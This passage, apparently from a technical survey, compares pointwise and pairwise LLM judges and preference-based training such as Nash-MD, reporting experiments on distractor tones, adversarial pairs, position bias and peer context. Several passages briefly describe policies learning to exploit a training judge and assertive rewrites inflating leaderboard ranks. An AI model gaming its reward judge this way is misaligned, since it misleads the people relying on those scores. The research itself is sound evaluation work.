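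A pairwise call also processes two responses, so it takes more compute than a pointwise call. Ranking-based rewards, covered later, reduce the number of calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), for instance, uses 21 calls per prompt instead of 28. The reward model in *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores and ranks the whole group in one call, but it gives up context independence.

### The equilibrium of a game between two policies

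In the game that Nash learning sets up, a policy is at equilibrium if no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

In the cyclic example, the equilibrium is to answer A, B and C a third of the time each. An opponent that always answers A then wins $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$ of the time, and so does any other opponent. The policy trained against a fixed C learned to answer B, which loses to A 70% of the time.

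Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, measure the distance from equilibrium with the duality gap. Without the penalty, the gap is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. It is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ for a policy that always answers B and 0 for the equal mix.

A small change in preferences also shifts the equilibrium only slightly. If A beats B 72% of the time instead of 70%, the equilibrium is about 32% A, 32% B and 35% C. C gains share because it beats A, which has become slightly stronger. Under the scalar objective without a penalty, the same change led the policy to choose A every time.

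A cycle does not always lead to a mix. If a fourth response, D, beat each of the other three 60% of the time, the equilibrium would be to answer D every time. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats every other. They also show that such a response becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of possible responses grows. But this second result assumes that people's rankings are random draws from a model in which no response can be more than a fixed factor stronger than another. It has little bearing on a prompt with a few candidate answers, one of which is clearly correct.

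The judge's preferences define the equilibrium, so whether a mix of responses is desirable depends on why those preferences form a cycle. If people really do differ over short answers, detailed answers and questions, the mix gives each group what it prefers some of the time. If the cycle comes from contrast effects, the judge's errors lead the policy to give worse responses some of the time.

Group win rates are closely related to this game. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) rewards each sample by the share of the policy's other samples it beats. It proves that, with a suitable update rule, the average of the policies produced during training approaches an equilibrium, so training doesn't need a separate opponent. Its experiments use simulated control tasks, not language models.

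The guarantee covers the average policy, but the current policy can keep moving around the equilibrium. If the policy mostly answers C, B has the highest win rate. As B becomes common, A does best, and as A becomes common, C does. Hu and colleagues warn that choosing the best response to the current policy at every step is unstable, so they add a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. Averaging the policies would avoid the problem, but storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory.

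### Why scores can mislead even without a cycle

Munos and colleagues argue that maximising a scalar score can go wrong even when the Bradley–Terry model predicts every preference perfectly. In their example, three responses have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. The best response beats the worst 90% of the time and beats the middle one 82% of the time. An unconstrained policy should always give the best response under both the pointwise and the pairwise objective.

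The objectives can favour different approaches if the policy can't choose its response freely. Suppose a risky approach produces the best response one time in three and the worst response otherwise, while a safe approach always produces the middle response. The risky approach has a higher expected score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the safe approach beats it slightly more than half the time, with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99}$.

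The difference arises because a score reflects the full size of a lead, while a win probability cannot exceed 1. The effect is tiny here but grows when scores are further apart. If the risky approach scores 10 one time in three and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 3.33. A safe approach that always scores 3 has a lower expected score but beats the risky one about 64% of the time.

Munos and colleagues get this result by requiring the policy to give the worst response exactly twice as often as the best. They say a strong KL penalty can have nearly the same effect, because it keeps the policy's proportions close to the starting model's. The example shows that the two objectives differ, but not how often the difference matters in real training.

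### The Nash-MD algorithm

Munos and colleagues designed the Nash-MD algorithm to stop the current policy from circling the equilibrium. It trains the policy against a blend of that policy and the starting model.

1. Build the opponent by blending the current policy $\pi_t$ with the starting model $\mu$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1: $\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate.
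2. Start from that blend and raise the probability of each response according to its win rate against it: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)}$.

Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, the starting model gives each a third of the time, $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The blend is 29%, 29% and 41%. Against responses drawn from the blend, A wins 48% of the time, B 52% and C 50%. The new policy is 29% A, 30% B and 41% C. The win rates favor B, as before, but most of the change from the current policy comes from blending in the starting model.

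Munos and colleagues prove that the policy itself, not just its average, converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included. With a suitable decreasing learning rate, its KL distance from that equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The proof assumes that the probability of every possible response can be adjusted separately and exactly. The bound can also be loose. With $\tau = 0.008$, the value in their experiment, it is still about 12.5 after 10,000 updates.

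The version for language models replaces the exact calculations with samples:

1. Pick a prompt and sample a response $y$ from the current policy.
2. Sample an opponent's response $y'$ one token at a time. At each token, average the log-probabilities of the current policy and the starting model, with weight $\beta$ on the starting model.
3. Have the pairwise judge estimate $P(y \succ y')$.
4. Change the policy's weights to adjust the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

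$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The $\tfrac{1}{2}$ is the chance that a response beats itself. It serves as the baseline, so this method doesn't need a value function. Each sampled response needs only one comparison, far fewer than if all pairs in a group were compared. At $\beta = 0$, the policy plays against itself (self-play). At $\beta = 1$, its opponent is always the starting model, which is similar to using a fixed reference answer, except that the opponent samples a new response each time. Blending one token at a time does not give exactly the same opponent as blending whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

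### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a pairwise judge and a scalar reward model of the same size, about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The judge agreed with human labels on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for the scalar model.

They then trained the same starting model for 10,000 steps with each method. A much larger model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The scalar policy in the table is the one trained on the scalar reward model.

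| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the scalar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-play ($\beta = 0$) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.125$ | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.25$ | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.375$ | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.5$ | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.625$ | 98.2% | 43.6% |
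| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.75$ | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting model as opponent ($\beta = 1$) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best Nash-MD policy beat the scalar policy about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not show that either approach is better, because the methods rely on different models of preference. The two policies were trained with different types of judge and different objectives. A run that computed win probabilities from the scalar scores, with the same opponents, would have separated the effects of these two differences.

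The 60% figure also comes from the best of several settings. As $\beta$ increases from 0.125 to 0.375, the win rate drops from 59.8% to 51.9%, then rises to 56.1%. These changes are larger than the sampling error of about 2 points, so they may reflect differences between training runs, and a repeat could produce a smaller lead.

Some of the policies' gains also seem specific to the judge used to train them. The self-play policy beat the scalar policy 74% of the time under that judge, with the KL penalty included, but only 49% of the time under PaLM 2. The two figures are not strictly comparable because of the penalty, but the gap is large.

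The comparison among the Nash methods is cleaner because they share a judge and a penalty and differ only in the opponent. Mixing a little of the starting model into the opponent worked at least as well as pure self-play, while mixing in a lot worked much worse. The policy trained only to beat the starting model did so less often than any other policy in the table. Munos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the training judge's preferences in comparisons with that opponent, which were absent from PaLM 2's judgments.

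## Experiments that add an irrelevant feature to a response

Researchers can test for contrast effects by adding a distractor feature to a response without changing its content. A distractor feature is a property, such as a confident tone, that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but may sway a judge. The same model then judges the response both alone and beside another, and researchers compare the results to see whether the distractor has more influence when the responses are read together.

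### The distractor-feature test

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran this test with three distractor features. OpenAI models rewrote responses to be assertive (confident and authoritative), prolix (dense and academic) or sycophantic (very polite and accommodating). Under the rewriting instructions, the models had to keep facts and figures unchanged and even preserve mistakes.

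The judges were four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers did not use GPT models as judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the responses. GPT models also had strong position effects, which the researchers could not correct without access to the token probabilities.

Each model judged responses in both ways. As a pointwise LLM judge, it read one response and scored it from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. As a pairwise judge, it read two responses and chose A, B or C, where C meant a tie. The researchers combined the results from both orders of the two responses, so position effects cannot explain why verdicts moved toward the rewritten response.

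The study used two datasets. IFEval-TweakSet has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Simple code can check these instructions, so the researchers knew which responses complied, and they told the judges to assess only compliance. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six models. Code cannot grade those answers, so Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, rewrote the losing one, and counted how often the judge switched to it.

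The table gives the share of MT-Bench verdicts that flipped, averaged over the three distractor features, and the share of ties on IFEval-TweakSet when both responses followed all three instructions.

| Judge | Flips, pointwise | Flips, pairwise | Ties, pointwise | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
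| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Overall, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of pointwise ones. Larger models did not consistently flip less often. The larger Llama model flipped more often than the smaller one in pairwise judging, while the larger Qwen model flipped less often.

The three distractor features had almost the same effect on pairwise verdicts, with flip rates of 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy. This is a little surprising, since a confident tone and a very polite one are quite different, so some of the flips may come from the rewriting itself. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the MT-Bench responses, and several of the models that wrote the originals were much weaker, such as LLaMA-13B. It may have made their answers clearer, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them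 on an open-ended question. The experiment had no control in which o3-mini rewrote the response without adding a distractor. A flip is also not always a mistake, since the original verdict may have been wrong. Tripathi and colleagues say that they measured departures from the judge's baseline, not accuracy.

IFEval-TweakSet gives cleaner evidence, because the correct verdict on two fully compliant responses is a tie. Pairwise judges almost never chose a tie, although the prompt offered it. Tripathi and colleagues report that the choices leaned toward the rewritten versions, which suggests that the distractor swayed the judges, since an unbiased judge that avoids ties would pick each version about half the time. Assertiveness had the strongest effect on the larger models, while the smaller ones often favored prolixity.

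### When the distractor hides a real fault

A judge could rate responses of equal quality as tied only because it gives almost everything the same score. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges could detect a real difference. For each IFEval-TweakSet prompt, they generated one response that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. They made the faulty responses assertive and left the correct one unchanged.

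The two larger models judged these pairs. Without the added assertiveness, both designs generally identified the compliant response, especially when the other broke more instructions. Adding assertiveness sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when the faulty response broke one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. The pointwise scores responded to a broken instruction but not to the tone, which is the study's best evidence that they were robust rather than insensitive. However, the experiment covers only one distractor feature and one kind of fault, and a judge can check a formatting instruction without seeing another response.

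The researchers also tested whether a model's developers could use the effect to raise its leaderboard rank. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo, which turns wins and losses into a rating, after converting the pointwise scores into wins and losses. They then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably when Llama-3.3-70B judged responses in pairs. The pointwise ranking changed less.

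The pointwise ranking was more stable, but it put GPT-4, the most capable of the six models, in the bottom three. The pairwise ranking was also odd, since it put GPT-3.5 below Vicuna-13B. The experiment therefore shows that assertiveness changes pairwise rankings more than pointwise ones, but not that pointwise scoring ranks models better.

In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues report that two Llama-3 judges gave intransitive preferences in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases, and that replacing one response in a set of three reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

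### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* (an earlier version appeared in 2024 as *PREPAIR*) that whether pointwise or pairwise scoring works better depends on the kind of pair. They used 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark for testing judges, rather than rewriting responses. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it but looks better on the surface. For ordinary pairs, they used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench.

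Five models judged each set in both ways. The table shows the pointwise judge's accuracy minus the pairwise judge's, in percentage points.

| Judge | Adversarial pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +16.3 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.8 | +12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | +5.0 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | −17.1 |

Pointwise judging was more accurate for every model on the adversarial pairs, and pairwise judging was more accurate for every model except Llama-3.1-8B on the ordinary ones. GPT-4o, for example, agreed with the human label on 52% of the MT-Bench pairs when it scored each response alone and on 69% when it compared them. (A chart in the paper gives a gap of 15.1 points for GPT-4o, but its tabulated accuracies, 52.29% and 69.41%, differ by 17.1.)

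On adversarial pairs, GPT-4o's pointwise judge was right on 280 of 319 and its pairwise judge on 274, a difference of only six pairs. The gap is large for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its pointwise judge was right only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Its pairwise judge was right 36% of the time, so it tended to prefer the misleading response. Scoring the responses separately removed most of that preference but did not make GPT-3.5-turbo good at the task. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are more informative, because their pointwise judges were right on about 83% and 78% of the pairs.

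An online version of the paper lists Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise accuracy on the adversarial pairs as 48.59% in one table and 61.44% in another. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because it matches the chart in the published version and only it reproduces the paper's reported average improvement of 24.48% from its new method. The second table may contain a copying error, since 61.44% is also the model's pointwise accuracy.

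### Correct reasons, wrong verdict

Jeong and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses draws a judge's attention to whatever difference is easiest to see. They compare this to an interviewer who is hiring a research engineer and picks Alice over Bob because she speaks more fluently, although Bob may have stronger technical skills. The difference in fluency might not have mattered if the interviewer had assessed each candidate against the job description.

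To see where the judgments went wrong, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing. This raised its pairwise accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36% to 40%. Two of the researchers then read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

This suggests that many of the errors came from how the judge weighed the flaws rather than from failing to notice them. But the prompt asked for weaknesses in both responses, so a judge would list some anyway, and it also listed some for the better response. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worse response's flaws may make the count less reliable. They also did not run the same analysis on pointwise errors, so the figure of 64 does not show that this kind of mistake is specific to comparison.

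### Reasoning about each response before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues built a method, PREPAIR, that combines the two designs:

1. The judge reads the instruction and response A alone, and writes a short assessment of its quality.
2. The judge does the same for response B, without seeing A or the assessment of A.
3. The judge reads the instruction, both responses and both assessments, and chooses the better response.

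In one case, the instruction is to generate an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. Response A lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and response B describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Human labelers preferred B. When GPT-3.5-turbo reasoned about both responses together, it chose A for being more comprehensive and criticized B for lacking variety. When it assessed A alone, it noted that the instruction asked for a single example and A gave several, and it then chose B.

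In that comparison, giving a single example seemed like a fault next to a long list, even though the user had asked for just one.

To test whether separation was responsible, the researchers included a control in which the judge wrote the same kind of assessment of each response, but with both responses in its input. The table gives accuracy on the adversarial pairs. In the "reasoning first" column, the judge wrote an ordinary explanation before its verdict.

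| Judge | Pairwise | Reasoning first | Control | PREPAIR | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 41.1% | 43.3% | 53.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 50.5% | 61.4% | 70.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 63.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

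PREPAIR was more accurate than plain pairwise judging for all six models, by 11 points on average. The paper's figure of 24.48% is the average relative gain, which is larger because several models started from low accuracy. Ordinary reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy for four of the six. For the four weaker judges, PREPAIR was about 9 to 17 points more accurate than the control, which used the same format, so their gain came mainly from writing each assessment without the other response in view. The difference was 2.5 points for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4o.

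The control makes this stronger evidence of a contrast effect than the comparison between pointwise and pairwise judging, which also differ in that one returns a score and the other a choice. PREPAIR and its control both end with a choice between two visible responses, but differ in whether the judge could see the other response when it wrote its reasons.

The method requires two more model calls for each new pair, although developers can store a response's assessment and reuse it in other comparisons. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, it was as accurate as plain pairwise judging with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but about 3 points less accurate with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It was more accurate than pointwise scoring with all four models.

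A judge may not need to assess the responses separately if it sets its criteria in advance. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote evaluation criteria for the instruction before comparing the two responses directly, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, almost as high as with PREPAIR. Combining the two methods gave 58.3%. Feng and colleagues had also found that judges were more consistent when they wrote out their criteria first. Reading two responses together may do less harm when the judge already has criteria, because the other response then has less influence on what the judge looks for.

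### Robust or merely insensitive

Pointwise scores flip less often, but a score that rarely changes also won't reflect real differences in quality. Suppose a judge's weighted scores for two responses are 5.2 and 4.9, and rewriting the second response in a more assertive tone raises its score to 5.3, which reverses their order. If the researcher rounds to whole numbers, all three scores become 5 and the assertive tone appears to have no effect. But rounding would also hide a 0.4 increase that came from correcting a factual error.

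Tripathi and colleagues report pointwise tie rates of 85% to 93%. These presumably come from whole-number or rounded scores, because averages weighted by token probabilities would almost never be exactly equal for two different texts. When two responses are known to be equal, a coarse scale favors the correct result, a tie, because it has few possible scores.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that pointwise scores can hide differences between responses that the same model detects when it compares them directly. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the reference labels favored one response, and GPT-5 identified it 78.5% of the time in a direct comparison. The advantage of comparison disappeared in a stricter test of choosing among four responses.

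Ties also affect the accuracy figures on MT-Bench, where human labelers could call a pair equal. A judge with very fine scores almost never ties, so it gets nearly all the pairs labeled equal wrong. A judge with whole-number scores can tie, but it may do so too often (see the later section on human preference labels). Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores on MT-Bench, so the low pointwise accuracy there could be due as much to the scale as to the judge.

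They tested this with 358 pairs from RewardBench that have no ties, using weighted scores in place of whole numbers. Pairwise judging still won for all four models:

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% |

The gap for GPT-4o was 3.6 points on RewardBench, compared with 17.1 on MT-Bench. Ties may account for much of the difference, but the two sets also contain different pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench is so high that it leaves less room for a gap. Pairwise judging still did better on both sets, which suggests that seeing the other response gives the judge some useful information on ordinary pairs.

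The advantage of pointwise judging on adversarial pairs may not hold for every kind of attack. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work and describes pairwise comparison as more biased toward verbosity and tone, but pointwise scoring as easier to fool with adversarial responses. LLMBar's adversarial pairs are designed around surface appeal, and pairwise judging seems to make judges more susceptible to it.

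### Why the results may not apply to trained scalar heads

Most of the judges in both studies were general models prompted to score or compare responses. Jeong and colleagues also tested Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned to evaluate text, and found a similar pattern. But Prometheus 2 also writes its scores as text, and neither study tested a scalar reward head.

Unlike a prompted pointwise judge, a scalar head has no whole-number scale, so it almost never gives two responses the same score. The high pointwise tie rates in the study by Tripathi and colleagues therefore cannot carry over to scalar heads. If a head's score rises even slightly with assertiveness, it will rank the assertive version of every otherwise equal pair higher. The study's flip rates might carry over, depending on how much the head's score changes with tone relative to how much it changes with quality.

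The training data could also make a scalar head worse. If the people or models that labeled its training pairs favored confident answers because of the contrast with more careful ones, the head would learn to reward confidence in every response. A policy could then learn to add the distractor, as the section on trained policies discusses.

### Tests with newer judges

No published study seems to have repeated either text experiment with judges released in 2026. Two papers test newer judges for related weaknesses. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that four general-purpose judges were sensitive to writing style when they evaluated research ideas. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests robustness to style, but it gives every judge the same pairwise prompt, so it cannot compare pointwise and pairwise designs.

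The closest replication, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), audited six models that judge the quality of speech clips, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four of them could judge clips both alone and in pairs. The researchers changed one property of a clip at a time and averaged the pairwise verdicts over both presentation orders.

Making a clip 6 decibels louder, with no other change, led all five pairwise judges to favor it, with an average preference of 58% (counting a tie as half a win). Pointwise scores moved much less. One judge gave the two clips identical scores although it preferred the louder one in pairs, and neither Gemini model's scores changed significantly. In another test, the pairwise judges preferred a wordier sentence to a simpler one with the same meaning 71% of the time, against 55% for human listeners. Pointwise scores showed no consistent preference.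 Extra length alone did not explain the result, because padding the simpler clip with silence or repeating it did not make it win.

These results match the text experiments and are ambiguous in the same way. Huo and colleagues observe that comparison exposes small differences that pointwise scores hide, and that this sensitivity gives irrelevant cues more influence. Some cues also affected pointwise scores. Four of the five models that scored emotional speech one clip at a time gave significantly different scores depending on the emotion, even though the speaker and the words were the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored happy clips above neutral ones, while human listeners tended to prefer the neutral clips.

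The study also included a scalar head, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on human preferences about how natural speech sounds. It scored quieter clips lower but did not score louder ones higher, so loudness affected scores even without a comparator. The study's human listeners preferred the louder clip 61% of the time, slightly more often than the pairwise judges did, so a scalar head trained on such preferences could learn to reward loudness.

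## Experiments that change the order, the company or the prompt

The distractor experiments altered a response and measured how much the verdict changed. Other researchers keep the response fixed and vary its context, so any change in the verdict must come from the judge.

*Comparator context* is the other answers to the same question that a judge reads along with the response being scored. *Prompt context* is everything the developer writes around the answers, such as instructions, a rubric, a rating scale and worked examples. Comparator context changes with every pair, and in training it depends on what the policy writes. Developers usually write the prompt once and use it for every response.

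A judge that generates its text by sampling can also change its verdict when nothing around the response changes, so it helps to know how often that happens.

### The same pair, fifty times

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of responses. The questions covered ten categories, including writing, coding, math and ethics. Response A always came from GPT-4o-mini and response B from GPT-4o. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, in randomized order, and could answer A, B or tie. It also scored each response alone 50 times, on a scale of 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of a pair's 50 comparisons that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

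| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Questions with the same verdict all 50 times | 11 | 14 |
| Mean gap between the two responses' average scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |

(The counts of unanimous questions come from the per-question results. The paper's summary gives 8 and 10.)

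On most questions the verdict hardly changed between runs, but on about a quarter of them a rerun had more than a one-in-five chance of differing from the most common verdict. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave in only 22 of 50 runs, so 56% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The rate could exceed 50% because there were three possible verdicts.

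Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judges often declare a winner where their own scores show no real difference, but the data do not quite establish this. The significance test compared all the A scores with all the B scores, so it would detect no difference if A were better on half the questions and B on the other half. With 50 scores averaged per response, the standard error of the gap on one question is only about 0.12, so a gap of 0.36 is three standard errors. Both responses also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ. Some of the small gaps were probably real, and a pairwise judge that picked the same winner every time may have been right.

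The pointwise scores also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 across repeated scores for the same response. A single score of 8 for one response and 9 for another is therefore weak evidence that the two differ.

The study's evidence on order is harder to use. GPT-4o-mini preferred response A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a bias toward the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written response A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the model's preference for its own writing may explain part of the result. Separate results for each order would distinguish the two effects.

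The flip rates may also reflect position effects, since the order of the responses varied between trials. At a sampling temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the judge's output, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini still had a 50% flip rate on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how OpenAI's servers compute the output, but a judge that always picked whichever response came first would also produce a 50% flip rate.

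### The same answer, with and without company

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested how judges react to other people's answers. An AI agent answered a factual question in one to three sentences, read statements attributed to six named people, and answered again. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judge models then rated the agent's second answer from 1 to 5, once blind, with only the question and the answer, and once informed, with the six statements as background.

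The blind rating is needed because the peers also changed what the agent wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier's average probability that the agent's answer supported the wrong claim was 14% without peers and 33% after six wrong ones. If judges had only seen the answers together with the peers, a lower rating could have come from a worse answer or from the judge's reaction to the peers. Rating the same text with and without the peers isolates the judge's reaction.

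Guerra and colleagues measure that reaction with a coefficient $\gamma_j$ for each judge $j$. Their model gives answer $i$ an underlying score

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the answer's quality, $\beta_j$ is the judge's severity and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only to informed ratings. The value of $d_i$ is +1 when all the peers are correct, −1 when all are wrong and 0 when they are split. A logistic function with fixed cutpoints converts $\mu_{ij}$ into the probabilities of the five ratings, so $\gamma_j$ is a shift in the log-odds of getting a higher rating.

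Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a coefficient of +0.637 on TruthfulQA. If it has a 50% chance of rating an answer 4 or 5 when blind, the coefficient implies a 65% chance beside six correct peers and a 35% chance beside six wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B had a coefficient of −0.327, so its rating moves the opposite way, and the same 50% becomes 42% beside correct peers and 58% beside wrong ones.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
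|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

MMLU-Pro covers knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge covers science. Each benchmark supplied 500 questions, and each of the four open judges gave 36,000 informed ratings per benchmark. The two GPT estimates come from separate fits on part of the data, so their sizes are not directly comparable with the others. Removing every rating in which the judge and the agent came from the same model family did not change the sign of any estimate.

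The four open judges rated the same answers, so the opposite signs must come from the judges. No single correction for company would work for all of them, because an adjustment that cancels Mistral's reaction would add to the error in a judge that reacts the opposite way.

The coefficient's sign does not identify the cause, though. A judge that treats the peers as evidence will rate a correct answer higher beside correct peers, which pushes the coefficient up, but will rate a wrong answer lower beside them, which pushes it down. A contrast effect, in which a correct answer looks better next to six wrong ones, would also push it down. Guerra and colleagues note that their model does not include whether the answer agrees with the peers, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

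The model also has no term for a judge that gives lower or higher ratings whenever it sees any peers. Such a judge would have a coefficient near 0, so Qwen's −0.01 on TruthfulQA does not show that the peers had no effect on its ratings.

The peers were background statements that the judge did not have to rate, so the experiment is direct evidence about pointwise LLM judges but only indirect evidence about pairwise judges, which must weigh a rival answer. A judge that grades a single response can still lose context independence if the developer includes other answers in its input, which can easily happen when the response comes from a discussion among several AI agents.

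However, the four open judges agreed little even when they rated the same answers blind, without peers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### The order of the options in a rubric

A pointwise LLM judge sees only one response, but many of its prompts contain a rubric that describes each score, and the judge picks the score whose description fits the response best. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this makes scoring a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favor a score because of its place in the list. They call this position bias, though it concerns the order of the scores rather than the order of responses.

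When the scores are listed in the usual order, from 1 to 5, a judge that prefers the last option looks the same as a generous one. The researchers therefore had each judge rate every response ten times, with the options in a different order each time, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no preference for any position would then pick each position 20% of the time. The table gives the results for 1,600 ratings of news summaries, each repeated in all ten orders.

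| Judge | Picked the option listed first | Picked the option listed last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

As with the peers, the direction of the preference depends on the judge. GPT-OSS-20B leaned toward the top of the list and Gemma-3-27B strongly toward the bottom, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. Gemma-3-27B's preference would raise its scores with the usual order and lower them if the developer listed 5 first.

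An instruction to ignore the order left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Rewriting the list as prose made the bias 21% stronger, so the list layout was not the cause. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third.

The order of the criteria also affected scores when a prompt asked for several at once, such as the coherence, fluency and relevance of a summary. Xu and colleagues tested each combination of judge and criterion and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions in the list averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8.

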